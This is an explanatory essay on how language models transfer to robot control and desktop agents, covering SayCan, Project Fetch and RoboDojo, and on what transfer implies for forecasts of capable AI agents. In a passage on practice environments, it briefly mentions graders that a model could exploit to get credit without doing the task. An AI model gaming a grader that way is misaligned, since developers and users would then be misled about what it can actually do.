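In 2022, Wenlong Huang and colleagues gave language models the name of a household task and a worked example, and had them list steps for VirtualHome, the simulated household described earlier. People judged many of the plans sensible, but the simulator could execute few of them. A plan might call for an action the simulator lacked, or for taking milk from a closed fridge. The team added a second language model that replaced each step with the most similar permitted action before the first model wrote the next one. This raised the share of executable plans from about 18% to 79% for Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, but people rated fewer of the resulting plans correct.

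Matching the wording of a step can't show whether the robot could do it at that moment. "Pick up the sponge" is a valid command even when the sponge is in another room. SayCan, published by Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google a few months later, scored each available skill $\ell$ by multiplying two numbers, given the instruction $i$ and the current state $s$:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = p(\ell \mid i)\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)$$

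The first is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step. The second is the estimated chance that the skill would work now, which the system learned through reinforcement learning. Suppose that a user asks for something to wipe up a spill, and the sponge is on a counter across the room. With invented numbers, three skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Language model's rating | Chance that it works now | Score |
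|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Go to the counter | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The robot goes to the counter, although the language model gave a higher score to picking up the sponge. Once it arrives, its chance of picking up the sponge might rise to 0.85, and the robot would choose that skill next.

Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable plan 84% of the time, and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. Without estimates of which actions were feasible, SayCan chose a suitable plan 67% of the time. Text pretraining thus supplied most of the planning, while action training supplied the feasibility estimates and the robot's skills.

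SayCan could only pick from a fixed list of skills. Code as Policies, a 2022 paper by Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google, had the model write a program instead. Given functions for finding, grasping and placing objects, a model could handle "put the smallest block in the bowl" with a line such as `pick(min(find("block"), key=size))`, followed by a call to `place`. Programs can count, compare, repeat and do geometry, and pretraining on code covers these operations well. But the functions available to a program still limit what it can do.

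### How much the supplied functions do

Fu (2026) measured that dependence in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*. The thesis's benchmark, CaP-Bench, compares programs written by 12 models with programs written by human experts, mainly on seven tasks, and varies how much each supplied function does. At one extreme, the program receives the full state of the scene and can pick up an object by calling a single function. At the other, it has to build the same behaviour from basic perception and control functions.

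The models' success rates rose as the functions became more powerful, so a high score partly reflects the skill of whoever wrote the functions. Faulty code explained only part of the difference in success rates, so many programs evidently ran without errors but still failed at the task. The models also trailed the experts.

Fu then built CaP-Agent0, a harness that performed nearly as well as the human-written programs on several tasks without training on those tasks. It matched and sometimes beat vision-language-action models that had received further training.

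By October 2026, a coding agent could work without the custom functions. Le Fil Robotique's *OpenRUA* (2026) describes a system that gives Claude Code terminal access to ROS 2, the software that many robots run on, along with its documentation and a few basic tools. The agent looks at the scene by reading files and moves the arm by writing programs. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, it completed 99.0% of tasks on CaP-Bench and 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO, another set of simulated tasks for an arm. Its designers wrote no grasping functions for it and did not train it on the tasks. ROS 2 still supplied the interface to the motors, and a great deal of documentation and code for ROS 2 is public.

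Programs also avoid the problem of slow models, because the model can finish its work before the robot moves. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes an experiment on a real robot with two arms and three cameras. A team developed programs with Claude Opus 5.5 for eight tasks, then ran each task 30 times with no model connected. The 92.1% success rate shows that a robot can benefit from a language model's work after the model is disconnected. Because no model could devise new responses during the trials, the programs had to contain the response to anything that went wrong.

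### Project Fetch: connecting to an unfamiliar robot

Before a program can move a robot, someone has to connect a computer to it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model helps with that. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

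The teams began with the manufacturer's hand controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write their own control program. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, for which online sources describe several methods and give some wrong advice. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method because of a false claim online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. That team was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position, although its program showed the operator only occasional still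 images instead of live video.

With two teams and one day, the experiment can't give a precise estimate of the benefit. The repeat had a much larger effect. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times with no human help beyond plugging in the laptop, entering the first prompt and approving commands. The times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished were:

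| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

In 2025, Opus 4.1 on its own got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling and say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort on robotics. If so, training aimed at other things transferred to a physical system, though that training included a lot of coding practice as well as text prediction.

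Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with poor control. People steering by hand had brought the ball back by watching where it rolled after each nudge and adjusting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the hardware was capable of it. The manufacturer's software handled the walking throughout.

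### What happens when the model gets closer to the motors

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied the interface more widely. They tested 12 models from several companies, all released before Claude Fable 5.2, on robots including a 29-joint humanoid, a four-legged robot and an arm with a gripper. For the legged robots, they paused the simulator while the model thought. The table gives some of the best results.

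| What the model controlled | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Joints, directly or through its own code | Standing a fallen humanoid up | No successes |
| A Python program that sets joint forces | Balancing a four-legged robot | Nearly two seconds |
| Small movements of the gripper | Moving objects in a kitchen | 5.5% of attempts |
| The same, with a cursor that reports distances | Ten of those kitchen tasks | 32% of attempts |
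| Speed and direction, with a trained walking policy | Eleven navigation tasks | 54 points out of 100 |

The cursor is a red cross that the model can move over the gripper's camera image to learn what is at a given point and how far away it is. It raised the score of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference, although they contain similar information. For walking robots, the most useful aid was a compass reading in degrees. Models used a precise number in text more easily than the same fact spread across an image.

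Models also consistently struggled to perceive space when controlling a real robot. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin, reasoned that it was to the left of a guide mark on the image, and walked the robot into the bin. No model completed a loop of the office corridors, because each lost track of whether the robot had already turned a corner.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating knowledge from perception. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both in text and through the cameras and controls of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always acted safely. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A model that avoids such a mistake in text evidently knows the relevant rule. The researchers designed the situations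 to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often models would fail in ordinary use.

Practice helped only on easy problems. In one navigation task, the model received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write every command in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer course it never succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

Language models did much better supervising a trained policy than moving the arm directly, but their supervision improved on the policy only in unfamiliar tasks. Berman and colleagues let the models accept, edit or replace each movement proposed by MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. On 40 familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the models overruled good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, some of the stronger models succeeded occasionally,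 and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

Google DeepMind has made the supervisor a separate product. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a model for "embodied reasoning", released in July 2026, with advances in understanding video, directing tools and coordinating several robots. These abilities suit a supervisor, which has to check whether a step has worked, call the right controller for the next one and assign tasks. The two models in the Mercedes-Benz trial described earlier divided the work between supervisor and controller in this way.

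### Claude Fable 5.2 and the case for general models

The scores of general models jumped in November 2026. *RoboDojo* (2026) introduces a benchmark with both simulated and real robots, including tasks where a small error in the path ruins an insertion, and tasks that use trained skills for unfamiliar goals. Anthropic ran its simulated part on four models:

| Model | Success on RoboDojo Sim |
|---|---|
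| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% |

The models control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that all the models used the same harness, and that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots. A shared harness makes the ranking fair, but the absolute scores depend on its tools, which Anthropic's summary doesn't list. In the cursor experiment, one tool improved a model's score about fivefold.

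Anthropic also released a video in which Fable 5.2 controls real robots that solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. The company says the model has improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. This does not rule out explicit training on other robot tasks, so the 64.9% is not a clean measure of transfer from text. Anthropic tried 18 tasks on real robots but gave no scores for them, according to *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026), a sceptical column on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

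易玉琴 (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet Huxiu that the release led some researchers to ask whether general models would make specialised robot models obsolete. An index from Playground, an evaluation company, lends some support to this idea. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. It attributes a more than ninefold rise in relative capability over three months to GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Relative capability had risen 2.4-fold over the previous year.

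That index tracks the leading system's odds of beating π0, the 2024 robot model, which now stand at 104 to 1. A ninefold gain in these odds sounds larger than it is, because it raises the share of comparisons won from 92% to 99%. Playground also reports that, on five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months. This is still much faster than in the year before, when the share rose from 17% to 25%. However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

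Other tests from the same month had worse results. Robots' Last Exam sets ten scenes from real jobs, such as making milk tea and coffee and working a till. The headline of Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that both Fable and Astra scored zero for physical manipulation. A model can make a lot of progress on a job with many steps and still score zero, but the result fits poorly with the idea that general models are ready to replace anything. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test closer to how an engineer would use such a model. The model practises each of ten tasks five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

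### The case that language models have changed little

ameliakmichael, in an essay written before Fable 5.2, argues that progress in robotics depends only weakly on the best general models. Robot policies already contain language models, but small ones, with 3 billion weights in π0 and 7 billion in Helix, a model from the company Figure. Once such a model can parse a command and recognise the objects on a table, a better one doesn't make the arm move any better. New general models had therefore caused little stir in robotics, and coding agents had not dramatically speeded it up. The essay suggests that the missing ingredient may be real-world data, which is slow to collect.

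The comparisons in the previous section support part of this argument, since it mattered little which recent model a policy started from. But the argument is about language models placed inside a policy. A model that writes programs or supervises controllers uses far more of its general ability, and ameliakmichael acknowledged that sufficiently capable models might suddenly change robotics this way. The results from autumn 2026 look like the beginning of such a change in simulation, but they are not yet evidence of one in factories or homes.

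General models can also affect robotics without controlling a robot. 易玉琴 reports that Google DeepMind uses Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated practice scenes from camera images and to analyse videos of failed attempts. If this works well, better language models would lead to better specialised robotics models.

Combining the two kinds of model may also work better on present tasks than using either alone. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports 48% on part of RoboDojo for GPT-6 Astra combined with π0.5. Anthropic's figure of 29.8% for Astra alone covers a different set of tasks, so the difference is only weak evidence that the combination does better.

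### Force, speed and touch

The strongest objection to relying on a general model alone is that it reacts too slowly. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 corrections a second, while the models they tested managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. According to the DoNews column, holding an object takes 20 to 100 force corrections a second, and Fable 5.2 manages one or two. The column also mentions a test in which a robot arm guided by a language model dropped or shifted 14 pieces in a board game.

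The column gives no source for these numbers, but simple physics supports the point. A cup that slips from a gripper falls 10 cm in about 0.14 seconds, so a model that receives an image twice a second will usually get the next one after the cup has landed.

A faster controller underneath the model can remove this limit. A gripper can tighten when its sensor detects slipping without using a language model, just as the robot dog placed its feet without Claude. The model can even write such a controller if the relationship between sensor and motor is simple. It is much harder to write one that balances a humanoid or controls fingers working a ribbon, because the right response depends on forces that camera images and manuals don't describe. Engineers still train those controllers on movement.

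Planning and code therefore suit tasks in which the scene stays still while the model generates its output, a camera shows most of what matters, and a reliable controller already exists. Examples include setting up unfamiliar hardware, sending a walking robot to inspect a room, sorting rigid objects slowly, and much laboratory automation, where a fixed arm can wait several seconds between movements. Catching, balancing and handling soft or slippery objects are unsuitable unless someone has already trained a controller for them.

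## What transfer implies for forecasts of capable agents

Anyone who forecasts when language models will become capable agents makes assumptions about transfer, even if the forecast never mentions it. The assumptions concern four quantities:

- The starting level is how well a model acts before any action training.
- The data requirement is how much action data it still needs to become reliable.
- The price is the cost of recording demonstrations or building places to practise.
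- The spread is how far training in one program, home or robot helps in the next.

The cost of training a capable agent depends heavily on how far training on one program transfers to others. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell them practice environments, which are simulated programs where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack may cost $300,000, and each task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Suppose an agent needs a $20,000 copy and 200 tasks at $500 each for every program it learns. Each program then costs $120,000, and 10,000 programs cost $1.2 billion. If training on one program also prepared the agent for nine others, the total would fall to $120 million.

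The model's initial success rate also affects the cost of training, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts before training began. A weaker model first needs demonstrations or easier tasks.

### How two forecasting models handle transfer

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used the human brain as a reference point to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Transfer affects the estimate through the horizon, which is roughly how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. *GPT-3*, a page in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI learning to write books. The horizon is short if skill with sentences accounts for most of the skill of writing a book,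 since the AI can then practise on short passages, but very long if the AI can learn only by finishing whole books and finding out whether they are good.

Cotra considered three possible horizons, measured in minutes, hours or years. Each step up multiplies the compute by 1,000, which gives estimates of $10^{30}$, $10^{33}$ and $10^{36}$ operations. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says training compute grows more than fourfold a year. At fourfold growth, a 1,000-fold increase takes five years, so the assumption about transfer from short tasks to long ones can move the forecast by a decade. The delay would be longer if growth slows after 2030, as Patel expects.

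Claude Opus 4.8 scores lower on the much longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0 than on OSWorld-Verified, which suggests that skill at short tasks only partly carries over to long ones. A single horizon also describes current training poorly, because a model learns most of what it knows from predicting tokens, with feedback at every step, and then practises on far fewer long tasks.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The model extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes with a 50% success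 rate.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has no separate term for data and assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, guesses that modelling data would lengthen the forecasts a little, at least where synthetic data can't fully replace real data.

For coding, that omission probably matters little, since code is plentiful and a program can check much of the work. It matters more for desktops and robots, where action data is scarce. The model covers those areas only indirectly, by forecasting when AI could take over AI research and perhaps find more efficient ways to learn. Its date for automated coding is therefore not an estimate of when a robot could clean a kitchen.

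The forecasts are also very sensitive to assumptions unrelated to data. The model has 33 parameters, including one that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this parameter can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, found that replacing accelerating growth with a steady exponential moved the date back five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, the steady exponential gave 2030.

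In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, which shows how much the forecast still depends on judgement.

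### A small exponent and a large uncertainty

Neither model uses the effective-data formula from the Python experiments, but that formula shows how much a term for transfer could matter. Rearranged to give the fine-tuning data $D_F$ that a model with $N$ weights needs to obtain a chosen amount of transferred data $D_T$, it reads

$$D_F = \left(\frac{D_T}{k\,N^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

For transfer from text to Python, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. Making the model ten times larger divides the fine-tuning data by $10^{0.38/0.18}$, or about 130. Doubling the effective data required multiplies it by $2^{1/0.18}$, or about 47. Starting from the earlier example of a model with 40 million weights, the formula gives:

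| Weights in the model | Effective data required (characters) | Python needed for fine-tuning (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 142 million | 300,000 |
| 40 million | 284 million | 14 million |
| 400 million | 284 million | 109,000 |

The second row counts only transferred data. Including the Python data, which is no longer negligible at that point, lowers the figure to about 11 million.

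The swings are this large because $\alpha$ is small, so meeting a slightly higher requirement takes much more Python. If practice tasks behaved the same way, a developer who planned to buy 10,000 of them at $500 each would expect to pay $5 million. The bill would rise to $235 million if the agent turned out to need twice as much effective data, or fall to about $39,000 if the requirement stayed the same and the model were ten times larger.

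These numbers aren't a prediction for agents. The exponents come from models that predicted text and code, they apply only while fine-tuning data is scarce, and nobody has measured their equivalents for clicks or robot arm movements. The exponents also varied within the original study. After pretraining on a mix of text and code, $\alpha$ was 0.096, which raises the factor of 130 to about 9,100 and the factor of 47 to about 1,400. A forecaster who applied the formula to agents could get very different dates by choosing different exponents.

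The useful qualitative lesson for forecasts is that larger models may need much less action data than smaller ones, even when they act no better at first. The results for the two largest Qwen models in OpenCUA are consistent with this. A gap in their performance appeared only after training on recorded actions, though the larger model was trained on more recordings.

### Can practice environments replace the missing data?

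Patel argued in June 2025 that a shortage of data would hold back computer use. Language models learned to write from the vast amount of text already on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of people operating computers. Patel thought practice couldn't quickly make up for this, because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing screenshots means each attempt takes more compute. Computer use also seemed to Patel a messier problem than training o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came two years after GPT-4 even though its training method looks simple in retrospect.

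Patel accepted that text might already teach models a lot about how interfaces work. The step-by-step results for Qwen2.5-VL support this for typing and choosing a control, but much less for dragging or recognising that a task is finished.

In the essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including hunting for receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him they expected agents of this kind by the end of 2026. OSWorld 2.0 is a reasonable stand-in for the tax job because it includes a similar expense-claim workflow. In early December 2026, the highest full-completion score listed for it was 44.3%. On this evidence, the researchers' date looks too early, but Patel's could still be met.

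In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that developers can build the training environments that the internet doesn't supply. Before GPT-3, researchers fine-tuned a language model for each narrow task. GPT-3, a much larger model, could handle many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar change when developers train agents by reinforcement learning in thousands of varied environments instead of a few. Barnett also ran the transfer-gap experiments described earlier.

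DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. By one estimate, a person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of continuous work to solve them. The same estimate finds that using as much compute for reinforcement learning as leading developers use for pretraining would require practice tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years.

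At the prices that Barber and Denain report, building tasks by hand on this scale would cost between $9 billion and $88 billion, since ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 44 million two-hour tasks. For comparison, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Interviewees also complained of buggy copies of websites, and of graders that a model could exploit to get credit without doing the task.

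Barnett and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper source of training tasks, called replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The new program can be checked against the original, and there is a lot of software to copy. Long replication tasks also reward the habits that agents lacked in OSWorld 2.0, such as noticing earlier mistakes and not settling for work that only looks finished.

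The three work at Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast. They doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all work, because a model that can copy software from a precise specification may still be poor at management or at planning outside software. Replication training would also give a model much more practice at writing code than at using a screen.

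Patel replies to arguments of this kind in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, developers would have no reason to pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel one skill at a time. He takes this spending as a sign that developers expect models to generalise poorly. He accepts that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once and share the skill among all its copies, but thinks most jobs also require many skills specific to one company.

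In one example from that essay, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel expects little spread, in the sense used above. He argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next task differs too, so a separate training run for each would not be worthwhile.

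The results so far partly support both sides. The best OSWorld scores rose from 42–45% in mid-2025 to 86% by August 2026, so the missing corpus did not keep agents from learning short desktop tasks. But Apple's scaling law and the experiments in *ComputerSD* both suggest that narrow practice does little for new tasks. Sufficiently varied environments seem able to replace much of the missing data, so the cost of building them is one of the most important numbers in the forecast.

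Computing power is another constraint. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning might gain only a millionth as much per unit of compute as pretraining did, because the model may produce hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. According to a later update to the article, the data behind the estimate are thin. The update also notes that reinforcement learning can make longer tasks possible at all, since older models almost never completed software tasks of more than about ten minutes, however long they were allowed to think.

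### How far reasoning carried over

Agents would need fewer environments if training on mathematics and code taught a general ability to get things done. Many people in the industry hoped for this when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. They had some grounds, because training models to follow instructions had generalised to almost everything users asked for.

80,000 Hours reports that reasoning training carried over less than hoped. During 2025, models became much better at mathematics, logic and code, but this didn't enable them to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company said that this had lengthened their own forecast, because it seemed to rule out one route to very fast progress. The article attributes the better agents of early 2026 to training specifically on agent tasks. One start-up founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed likewise observed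 that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than other kinds.

Outsiders cannot check this testimony because companies publish too little about their training, but it agrees with the few controlled results. A model that Cao and colleagues trained on software repair improved far more at repair than at other agent tasks.

Some later results look more favourable. Claude Opus 4.7 connected to a robot dog and controlled it in minutes, although Anthropic had made no concerted effort on robotics, and Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on simulated robot tasks. In both cases the model acted largely by writing code or calling tools. Coding skill may therefore transfer widely because code can operate so many things, even if mathematical reasoning does little to help an agent that has to click. A forecaster should then ask how much of the work an agent can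 do through code.

### Moravec's paradox as a forecasting rule

Some forecasters rely on a simpler rule, Moravec's paradox, and expect the tasks that people find easy, such as folding clothes, to be the last ones that AI learns. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that the paradox has no predictive value.

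The main objection to the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for AI, and vice versa, is that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Most of the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the two kinds of difficulty will seem opposed even if they are unrelated across all tasks.

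The essay also disputes the evolutionary explanation that abstract reasoning is easy to reproduce because it is a thin, recent layer of the mind. Reasoning programs of the 1970s worked in closed worlds such as stacks of blocks but failed in open ones, where reasoning requires common sense. Perhaps reasoning can't be separated from the skills that evolved earlier.

Computer vision shows how the rule can mislead. It was a standard example of something hard for machines until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough existed before Moravec's book came out in 1988, but researchers lacked graphics processors and the idea of using them for AI. The essay warns that expecting slow progress in robotics because movement is "hard" could be a similar false comfort. Breakthroughs on that scale are rare, though. Redwood Research, an AI safety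 organisation, counts perhaps two in the past 20 years that massively broke the trend: deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining.

The criticism is convincing against using human effort to measure how hard a task is for AI. It applies less to the narrower idea that text teaches a model little about things people rarely write down, which researchers can test and which doesn't depend on how hard the task is for people. Claude quickly connected a computer to an unfamiliar robot, a task that is hard for most people but well documented. It failed to nudge a ball back across a room, which people find easy but rarely document. The idea describes only a model's starting ability, because developers can record or simulate what nobody has written down.

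Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, conclude in their newsletter that society doesn't need to predict breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly enough for people to adapt. For example, Waymo was testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years before many policymakers paid attention.

### Time horizons outside software

METR compared progress in different kinds of work in July 2025. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the organisation took nine existing benchmarks and fitted the same curve to each. If $t$ is how long a task takes a person and $h$ is the system's time horizon, the chance of success is

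$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At METR's usual value of 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

| Kind of work | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
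| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in most of the early failures on OSWorld, so METR considered whether they could explain the gap. But agents on WebArena were also far behind even though they could read the page as text, so clicking is probably only part of the reason.

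The estimate for computer use is rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed a value for $\beta$. It warned that this method can be very inaccurate far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks. It also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

METR's expectation of rapid exponential growth has held up well so far in a crude check against later scores. The median OSWorld task takes a person 112 seconds, or about 155 after METR's correction for the students who failed. If every task were of median length, Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified would correspond to a horizon of about 17 minutes, and its 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the median is 1.6 hours, to about 20 minutes. The two estimates may agree partly by luck, but both suggest that the horizon grew from about 2 minutes in March 2025 to nearly 20 by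 June 2026, doubling every four and a half to five months.

However, the gap with software doesn't seem to have closed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the best software horizon was near that limit, it was about 50 times longer than the horizon for computer use. Two more years of development apparently brought computer use only to roughly where software had been.

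A 50% chance of success is also too low for most uses. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that requiring 80% success reduced a one-hour software horizon to about 15 minutes, and that requiring 99% would reduce it to less than a minute if the curve still held there. The choice of task matters just as much. An analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Real work also depends on context that benchmarks leave out. A model can write a good email in seconds, but it can't answer a job offer without knowing whether the person who received it wants the job.

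### Forecasts of OSWorld scores

OSWorld is useful for checking forecasts because several people predicted what the best score would be by a given date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 when the best score was 38%, forecast 65% for "mid-2025". *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) found in mid-July that the best score had reached only 45.2%, and suggested that the whole scenario might unfold at half the predicted speed. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August.

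*Checking in on AI-2027* later argued that the forecast had come true in September, a few weeks late. The agent that beat the forecast, built by Simular, ran GPT-5 ten times on each task and kept the best attempt. It was also tested on OSWorld-Verified, the revised test, so whether the forecast succeeded depends on how strictly one reads it. Either way, the July gap was poor evidence about 2027. A benchmark record can jump by 20 points when somebody releases a new model or harness, so a forecast for a particular month is partly a forecast of release dates.

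At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people, most of whom had worked in AI for only a short time and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with what happened. A footnote in Epoch AI's essay on time horizons also included a forecast.

| Forecast | Best score when made | Predicted | Result |
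|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 38% | 65% by the end of August 2025 | Passed about September, with ten attempts per task |
| AI Digest survey, median | 24.5% | 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI | 42.5% | Over 85% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% at the end of 2025, and 86.0% in August 2026 |

In the survey, forecasters who gave lower numbers often argued that language models would transfer poorly to OSWorld because it requires skill with images, which they are weak at. Those who gave higher numbers saw the remaining failures as engineering problems that more effort would solve. The higher forecasts were closer, partly because models can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. The first group may have been right that models are weak with images, but they overestimated how much OSWorld depends on that skill.

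Epoch AI's own forecast was too high. Scores rose by 30 points between the footnote and the end of the year, then took up to eight more months to gain the last 13 points. A fast rise through the middle of a benchmark is weak evidence of how long the hardest or faultiest tasks will take. Forecasts can also be too cautious about those tasks, as when a commenter on the July post thought grading problems might stop progress at around 70%.

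In coding, the same survey predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5%. The survey therefore overestimated progress in coding, where pretraining helps most, and underestimated it on the desktop, where pretraining helps less. One explanation is that coding was already further along and had less room to improve. Another is that developers spent heavily on the skills that desktop agents lacked. Weak transfer predicts a low starting score, but developers also train agents more on valuable tasks where they score poorly.

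The AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had forecast in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that agents would impress people in demonstrations but struggle to find widespread use.

Timothy Lee's verdict in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (2025) was also about use. He tested three agents in June 2025. The best of them, OpenAI's Operator, misread a shopping list and put only 13 of its 16 items in the online basket. A second attempt took more than 30 minutes and required several interventions, while Lee placed the order by hand in less than four minutes.

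Lee expected developers to fix such flaws, so the rough doubling of OSWorld scores since then doesn't refute Lee's claim that people would still gain nothing from watching an agent click through a website. OSWorld 2.0 offers some support for that claim, since GPT-5.5 did most of its work there without clicking. If agents continue to move away from the screen, Lee's title could prove right about the interface but wrong about the agents. Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about what agents will be able to do, and forecasting whether people will adopt them requires different evidence.

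### Forecasts about robots

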